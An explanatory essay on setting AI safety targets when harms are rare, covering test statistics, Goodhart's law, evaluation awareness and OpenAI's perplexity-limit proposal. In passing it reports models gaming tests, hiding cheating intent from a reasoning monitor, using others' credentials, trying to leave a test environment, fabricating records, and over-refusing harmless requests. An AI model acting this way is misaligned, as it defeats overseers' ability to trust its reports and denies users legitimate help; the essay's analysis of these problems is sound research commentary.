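# How AI developers should define the target of safety work when success cannot be fully measured

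## What a safety target is, and why success cannot be fully measured

A safety target is the aim an AI developer states for its safety work, and people use it to judge that work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models, test them and decide whether to release them, and at each step they need to know what the safety work is for and when they have done enough. Some harms are common enough to count, such as abusive replies from a chatbot. Others are rare or have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or working covertly against the people running it. "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it," OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (2026), where alignment means that a model behaves as its makers intend. But developers are least able to measure the harms they most want to prevent, and they still have to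 choose a target.

Suppose a town council's goal is for children to reach the primary school unhurt. Injuries are too rare in any one year to guide its decisions, so the council records the average speed of passing cars. This speed is a metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the council cannot measure directly. The council's target is to bring the average below 20 miles an hour by next summer. The 30 on the road sign is a limit, a value that no driver may exceed. The council will also post a crossing guard once traffic passes 400 cars an hour. That figure is a threshold, a level that triggers a further step. AI developers use "threshold" more loosely. Their capability thresholds fit this definition, since a model that reaches the stated level of ability must get further safeguards, but a "risk threshold" is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

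Children can still get hurt after cars slow down, for instance because a bus stop is badly placed. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) collects the ways in which metrics and goals diverge, and two of them bear directly on AI. First, what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. Second, when the outcome comes too late to record, nobody knows how the intermediate measures relate to it. *Tests make creating AI hard*, a forum post on research incentives, argues that a surprisingly good result on a measure is a reason to revise one's picture of the problem, but someone who has made the measure the target sees only success and revises nothing.

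### Three kinds of safety target

A single-metric target is one measured number that the developer tries to improve or keep within a limit, such as the share of harmful requests in a fixed test set that a model refuses. Outsiders can check the number, and a decline from one model to the next is immediately visible. But the number covers only what the test contains, and it is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target.

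A total-risk target is the expected harm from all causes, which the developer tries to reduce or keep below some level. In principle, the developer calculates it by multiplying the probability of each way things could go wrong by its severity, then adding up the results. The developer can then compare, for example, money spent on cyber safeguards with money spent on biological ones. But someone has to estimate the probabilities, including those of events with no track record, and any cause that nobody thought of is counted as zero.

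A developer with a holistic target uses judgment to weigh several goals together instead of reducing them to one number. It might try to prevent catastrophic misuse, keep its models honest, protect users' privacy and keep the product useful, settling conflicts between these goals case by case. This lets the developer consider evidence that can't be quantified, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer weighed the goals fairly or chose what suited it.

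### Rare harms and clean tests

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. (He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president.) Crash tests give carmakers a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and steering faults tend to appear on quiet roads first. If a fault is missed, the usual worst case is a handful of accidents, a recall and a changed design. Karnofsky admits that this account is simplified, but the contrast with AI holds because carmakers can observe most of their problems while the stakes are still low.

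The worst AI harms are rare, and rarity alone puts them out of reach of ordinary testing. Suppose a model fails on a task with probability *p*, and each test is an independent draw from the same tasks that the model will meet in use. The chance that all of *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the conventional 95% level, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the *p* that solves

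(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without failure, the developer can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that handles ten million tasks a day could stay within that rate and still fail about ten thousand times a day. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 4.7 million trials. A 3,000-trial test would have a 99.7% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a million uses. A large company can afford to run three million short chat exchanges, but three million hour-long tasks by an AI agent (a model that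 takes actions with software tools) add up to about 340 years of running time.

### Harm that never appears

When a year passes without a disaster, developers cannot tell from that alone whether a safeguard prevented one or was never needed. They can count the requests it blocked, but they cannot observe what the people who made those requests would otherwise have done.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the arithmetic above, five years without one would still be compatible with a yearly probability as high as 45%, even if the risk were constant. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* that the true risk by default keeps rising until it materialises, and that the absence of a big disaster so far offsets the rise only modestly. The Anthropic assessment he discusses rates alignment risk as "very low" but higher than for models before its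 Claude Mythos Preview, an increase that could not have been inferred from a count of past disasters.

### Models and settings change between test and use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an OpenAI model trained for long-running tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and found that better results on those tests carried over to safer behaviour in use. Developers can therefore learn to measure a known problem, but in this case OpenAI built the tests after the problem had occurred, inside the company, where the damage was containable.

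A test can mislead even when the model mistakes it for real work. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs one company's security in a convincing exercise and is then deployed in a cybersecurity role unlike the exercise.

Karnofsky describes three more drastic versions of the gap. In the "King Lear" problem, named after the king who judged his daughters' loyalty while he still held power, AI systems that behave well under human control may stop doing so once they could take control themselves, and nobody can cleanly test that situation. In the "lab mice" problem, researchers have to study today's systems to learn about more capable ones that do not yet exist. The "first contact" problem concerns systems far beyond human ability, for which there is no precedent.

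The lab mice problem has eased since he wrote, when he could point to few AI systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors. Infobae reported in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) that by December 2026, OpenAI's automated audits had caught models using other people's credentials, trying to leave a closed test environment and fabricating records. Researchers now have real examples to study, but this also means the dangers are closer.

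### Evaluation awareness

Karnofsky's remaining problem is named after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who looked clean for years while doping. If a developer trains a model against deception and then sees fewer deceptive incidents, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at working out when someone would catch it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, makes those explanations harder to separate. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate: recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and acting on it. The published figures differ in which of these they measure, so they do not form a single series.

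Models' ability to recognise tests is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. The questions were chosen from a pool of 20 to suit that model. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 on a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, but they used different transcripts and questions. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.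 They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

How often models say they suspect they are being tested varies widely. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1–2% for the earlier Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no voiced suspicion in most openly available models, even in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct. A low rate is only weak evidence that models don't recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test and not mention it.

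Awareness of being tested matters for a safety target if it changes behaviour. The most informative study of this is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in comparable situations from real use. Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that the models voiced awareness in 57.0% to 83.7% of tests and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. They also behaved worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

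The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it tested resistance to malicious planted instructions. The latter group presumably read the warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in a test, results did not change significantly, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved them sharply in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

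Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the improper shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative. Together with the OpenAI result, though, it suggests that a developer cannot correct its test scores by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error changes with the model and the test.

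Anthropic has tried looking inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader knows that the audit is less reliable but cannot tell what to do about it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment at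 all because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### When the trials are not independent

The 3/*n* bound requires independent trials that resemble real use, and evaluation awareness undermines both conditions. If a model behaves differently in tests it recognises than it does elsewhere, trials without failures bound only its behaviour in tests. Increasing the number of trials from three thousand to three million would provide no more information about real use.

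Partial recognition does less damage, but the loss of evidence is still large. Suppose a model recognises between 57.0% and 83.7% of 3,000 tests, the range in which OpenAI's models voiced awareness of being tested, and the recognised tests carry no information about real use. That leaves between 1,290 and 489 useful trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to somewhere between 1 in 430 and 1 in 163. These bounds are optimistic because they ignore tests the model recognises without saying so. Repetition also reduces the number of useful trials. If 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 scenarios, and all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the developer has run only 30 trials and can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 10.

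The calculation also fails when there is an adversary, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. The risk then depends on whether someone can find a failing input with the time and money they are willing to spend. If a model fails on one input in a million, an attacker who uses a machine to try 3 million random inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as before. An attacker who learns from near misses will need fewer tries. The attacker can then reuse the failing input and share it with others. Developers run such searches themselves, and any failure they find is solid evidence that the model can fail. However, they cannot estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because the inputs were not a random sample.

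### Unlimited pursuit

These limits on measurement can lead to unlimited pursuit of any kind of target. Pursuit is unlimited when the target, as worded, always calls for more safety, however much the developer has achieved and however much the next step would reduce usefulness, privacy or other safety work. A strict target can still have a stopping point. For example, a developer that can run 3 million representative trials can meet a target of "fewer than one failure in a million" and stop.

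Success can be impossible to measure fully for two reasons. Some targets give a direction but no stopping point, so no result could ever count as enough. Others name a stopping point that nobody can show they have reached. For example, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion independent trials without a failure. All three kinds of target can have either problem.

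| Kind of target | A direction with no stopping point | A stopping point that nobody can show they have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Single metric | Raise the refusal rate on harmful requests | Fewer than one failure in a billion uses |
| Total risk | Reduce the risk of catastrophe as far as possible | Keep the yearly risk from all causes below one in a million |
| Holistic | Keep improving honesty, security and human oversight | Release only when no serious concern remains |

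The two forms need different fixes. If the stopping point is missing, the developer can write one down. Manheim points to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means seeking an option that is good enough by a stated standard instead of the best one. If the developer cannot prove that it has reached the stopping point, another number of the same sort will not help, and it has to decide what evidence it will accept in place of proof. No company tests forever, so if the target does not determine when the work ends, a budget or release date will, and that limit will become the standard for what is safe enough.

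## Aiming at a single metric

A developer that states its safety target as a single number has a stopping point that anyone can check. Suppose a model must refuse at least 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests. If it refuses only 989, it has missed the target, and a manager with a release date to meet cannot argue otherwise.

### The case for one number

Customers can use a number to compare two companies that could otherwise only describe their safety work. Outsiders who have the test and access to the model can also check a reported number by running the same 1,000 requests and counting the refusals, which they can't do for a company's private judgment that it weighed everything carefully.

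Rival developers can also agree on a number more easily than on a judgment. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. If two companies agree to stop at the same measured value, each can ask to see the other's measurements.

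Much depends on whether the developer maximises the metric or only uses it to trigger a decision. A developer that maximises it trains and selects models to push the score as high as possible, which rewards any change that raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with safety. If the metric is only a trigger, the developer acts when the score crosses a line, for example by investigating more closely when refusals drop below 95%. This creates less pressure to raise the score as long as nobody minds much what the decision is. But if a bad score would delay a product worth billions of dollars, the people who built the product have a strong reason to influence the score.

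### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In its basic model, a regulator cannot observe its goal *G*, so it permits only options whose measured score *M* is at least *c*. A simple pass mark is therefore enough to cause the problem, and raising it makes the problem worse.

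The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose the score is the true goal plus an independent error, *M* = *G* + *N*, where *G* and *N* are both normally distributed with mean zero. When two variables are jointly normal, the best estimate of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. Because the noise is independent of the goal, the covariance of *G* and *M* is just var(*G*), so

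E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*N*)).

If the two variances are equal, the expected true value is half the score.

Suppose a model's safety score is its true safety plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a developer trains 10 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will on average score about 2.2 and have a true safety of about 1.1. With 1,000 versions, the average winning score rises to about 4.6 and the true safety to about 2.3. The extra selection is worth doing because it yields a safer model, but a developer that treats the score as true safety will overestimate by about 2.3 instead of 1.1. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form of Goodhart's law as unavoidable for any inexact metric. A developer that knows both variances can correct for the overestimate by shrinking the score toward the mean.

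In the extremal variant, the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for, so its readings no longer predict damage. Refusal rates may behave similarly. Among models that refuse between 50% and 90% of dangerous requests, a higher rate might well go with better judgment, but a model might get from 99% to 100% by refusing anything that mentions chemistry.

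The causal variant occurs when someone changes the metric, or something that affects it, without causing a matching change in what it is meant to measure. A teacher who drills pupils in general exam technique raises their marks, but the marks become a worse measure of what the pupils know. A developer does the same if it trains a model on prompts laid out like those in its safety test.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they say may be legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money. In AI development, the second party can be a rival company, a team under pressure to ship, or the model itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from researchers whose AI systems surprised them. In one, an algorithm playing a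 video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke misbehaviour, so these surprises generally came up during other work. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because its editors were looking for surprising cases.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

In the regressional example, the true goal keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. That depends on the noise being normally distributed, which makes huge errors extremely rare. If huge errors are more common (statisticians call this a heavy tail), a very high score is more likely to come from an error than from real safety.

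Suppose *G* is still normal with variance 1, but the noise follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The expected value of *G* for a large score *m* is then roughly 4/*m*. An option that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 0.4, and one that scores 20 has about 0.2, so a developer who picks the higher score will pick the worse option. As scores grow further, the expected true value falls towards zero, which is what the developer would get by picking at random.

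The goal can fall below that level only if the error and the goal are linked, for example because a model raises its score using effort that would otherwise have served the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats this as the likely default. Drawing on recent mathematical work, it argues that under strong optimisation the developer's real aim can become negatively correlated with the measure and decline without limit. It expects a gap between the aim and the measure partly because developers cannot write down exactly what they want. It also argues that training does not fully achieve even what they do write down, because models have limited capacity, data is finite and the training process stops short of the best solution. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, the paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise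 general-purpose AI.

The weakest part of this argument is its claim about what happens by default. The measure will certainly differ from the goal, but how they differ is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests a milder difference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than it was before training. They then examined the errors of some openly available reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't settle what happens with more capable systems that can search harder for mistakes in their scoring.

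### What happened when researchers pushed a score

The classic experiment on aiming at a single metric is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that it rates highly. The paper examined how far this training could go before the chatbot got worse by people's real standards. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold standard. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They could then track both the proxy score, given by a smaller model, and the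 true score, given by the gold standard.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score typically rose, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When they optimised by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the gain in the gold score fitted the curve

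*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. On this fit, a developer that goes twice as far as the best point loses everything it had gained. Larger reward models and more training data put the peak further out and made it higher. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

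Coste and colleagues (2023) later found that training several reward models and trusting only what they agree on nearly eliminated this decline in a similar set-up. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using several models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share some of the same errors. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in newer training methods that use no separate reward model.

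Training a model against a safety metric can make the metric misleading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and flag signs that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. When they rewarded the monitored model for avoiding flags, it learned, with enough optimisation, to keep cheating while leaving its intention out of the written reasoning. The drop in flags looked like progress, but the developer could no longer rely on the monitor to detect the cheating.

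### Refusing harmless requests

A safety score based on refusals can rise at the expense of helpfulness. A model can score 100% on a set of dangerous requests by refusing everything. Even a model that doesn't go that far may learn to refuse whatever sounds dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a program.

The 2025 conference paper *OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, tested 32 models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and on 600 toxic prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A comparison across models cannot show that raising one refusal rate caused the other to rise, because the companies that built them differ in many ways.

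*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes Anthropic's work on classifiers, separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. The team offered outsiders a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. The prototype succeeded by that measure, but it also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. The team then built a version designed to refuse fewer harmless requests. It stopped more than 95% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though participants in a later public trial broke it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for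 a newer design. The two later refusal figures measure slightly different things, but both are far below 44%.

Over-refusal is therefore avoidable. Anthropic reduced it by tracking a second metric. But a developer that tries to stop jailbreaks while keeping refusals of harmless requests under a limit is no longer aiming at a single metric, because it has to trade one aim against the other. How people handle aims that nobody measures is a topic for the discussion of targets made of several goals.

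### Safety scores that measure capability

A safety score can also rise when nobody has done any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of language models ordinary capability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then measured how closely popular safety benchmarks correlated with that score. The correlation was around 0.8 for a test of truthfulness and a test of ethical knowledge. It was weak for other benchmarks, and scores on a benchmark of hazardous weapons knowledge got worse as models became more capable.

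If truthfulness scores have a 0.8 correlation with general capability, capability accounts for about 64% of the variation in scores between models (0.8²), leaving about 36% for everything else, including safety work. A company can therefore train a larger model, accurately report a better truthfulness score and call it safety progress, even if only capability has improved. To claim progress beyond that, it should show that the new model scores better than its general capability would predict.

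*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes when nothing is at stake, then puts the model under pressure to state something else. Larger models knew more, but they were not more honest. An older truthfulness test would have counted their greater knowledge as an improvement in safety.

High correlation with capability is a fault in a metric only if the metric is supposed to measure safety. A developer that wants to know how powerful its model is needs a metric with that correlation.

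### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026, proposes using a numerical measure of capability to set shared limits and decide when to slow down. Pachocki had been moving towards this for some months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

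The number comes from pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. To measure how well it has learned, OpenAI shows the model text that it kept out of training and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that really came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

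log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values of both are better. A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 10 and a log-perplexity of about 2.3. A model that predicts every token correctly and with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

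OpenAI published values for its models going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. It takes the measurements on code from its internal codebase. The last two columns of the table below convert the published values, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean.

| Model or stage | What OpenAI associates with it | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
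|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model | Solutions to open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window ahead | Unknown "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities mostly emerge unplanned from pretraining and that later training draws them out. Ordinary benchmarks become less informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, models had more or less mastered the tests of the GPT-3 era, while perplexity has stayed informative across every generation. He is particularly worried about AI systems improving pretraining itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve them one after another. He thinks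 something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, too fast for progress in alignment and monitoring to keep up.

Pachocki therefore proposes a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some agreed standard. They would then set the next limit. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he did not set a first limit or a date.

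### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

OpenAI acknowledges four problems with the metric. One is that companies cannot easily compare their scores, because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. They also split text into tokens differently, which makes comparison harder. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 800. If the first model's software divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the second's divides it into 800 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0, which makes it look much weaker. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens would remove this difference, but not the one caused by training data.

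Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It matters only because unknown abilities tend to appear when it falls.

The third problem is that perplexity does not reflect advances made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity is the sum of a floor (the entropy of the data) and the model's avoidable error. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove about 17% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.3, but half of it if the floor were 0.6. Near the floor, small drops in log-perplexity correspond to large gains in ability, so a developer cannot judge the size of a gain from the size of the drop. *General capability—and capabilities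 generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection to capability scales in general. It compares prediction loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

### Replies from supporters and critics

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on. Zvi Mowshowitz included her reply in his newsletter, thezvi. Another METR employee, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power, because much of developers' progress now comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, while perplexity reflects the ones made in pretraining.

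Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was valid because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use the data. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies would need new test sets and a score per byte.

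Outsiders cannot repeat a measurement made on a private codebase, which is a problem for the claim that they can check a number. If OpenAI published the code, other companies could train on it, by accident or on purpose, and their results would then mean little. A trusted body could hold the data and run the test for everyone, but the proposal does not name one.

Critics have questioned what the perplexity scores show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the published curve was an artefact of measurement, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Mowshowitz supports the metric and urges Anthropic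 and Google to publish their scores, but he asks how much of the link between perplexity and mathematical ability exists only because everything was improving at the same time.

That doubt applies to the window of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki arrived at it by extrapolation, not by estimating risk, and he says he does not know what will appear there. Even if the reading is precise, the reason for stopping at 0.70 rather than 0.72 is a guess. A rough limit could still be worth having, because developers would otherwise have no shared limit.

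The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer described as agreeing to the limits, though Microsoft supported publishing scores. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* leaves open whether rivals, especially Anthropic and the makers of freely downloadable models, will accept a shared cap. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic had already chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing.

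### The statement of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy. They wrote that OpenAI regards perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ", as the most promising basis for shared thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. They also wrote that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

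The statement also calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", an aim that Pachocki's post did not contain. According to the statement, these limits should apply even if alignment succeeds completely, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment will hold back progress in the near term, and that society will then have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

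Perplexity is poorly suited to this second aim, limiting AI "relative to people", because AI passed human level at next-token prediction years ago, when it could do very little else that people can do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict the next token in ordinary web text and found them worse at it than even small language models of the time.

The evolving limits set a stopping point at any given time, so they are not an unlimited pursuit of safety. But they could fail in the opposite direction, because a limit no longer restrains anything if developers raise it whenever they approach it. By the statement's own account, interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment".

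### Whether a ceiling escapes Goodhart's law

A capability ceiling avoids the most familiar problem with aiming at a single metric, an inflated safety score, because lowering perplexity doesn't improve a developer's safety score. Developers were already lowering perplexity for commercial reasons, and according to Pachocki the gains in ability have been real.

Once models reach the limit, developers will still want more capable ones, and will prefer those within the limit that can do more than their perplexity suggests. This reverses the regressional variant, in which selecting for a high score favours models whose measurement error inflates their score. Selecting for ability under a cap instead favours models whose error hides some of what they can do. After a few years, a reading of 0.70 could indicate a considerably more capable model than it did when everyone agreed on the limit. A less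 scrupulous company could also leave code out of its training data to get a weaker reading on a test made of code, while losing little ability elsewhere.

Developers already make heavy use of the main way around the ceiling, which is to improve models through reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) after pretraining. According to thezvi, OpenAI's published curve shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's value in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. OpenAI's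 curve is somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and OpenAI may not have corrected for that.

A developer can also make a model more capable at run time by letting it reason for longer. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of how much the user spends on running it. An evaluator can report the score at the point where further spending stops helping, or fix a score and report the spending needed to reach it. The first method fails if the score never levels off. Because ability depends on spending, the same base model could be harmless on a small budget and dangerous on a large one, even though its perplexity is the same.

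A ceiling could still be useful. Pachocki can reply that reasoning only draws out what pretraining put there, so a cap on pretraining still limits what reasoning can achieve, and that the surprises he fears come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining has also started to advance again, and Mowshowitz describes the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as huge. A perplexity limit would restrain those advances now, even though it would have missed the progress of 2023 to 2025. No such limit has ever been in force, so there is no direct evidence of how much effort developers would shift to reasoning in response. It seems safest to expect a good deal, since they already know how to improve reasoning and doing so is profitable. Most of the restraint would then have to come from the "other measurements", starting with tests of the finished model at a stated level of run-time spending.

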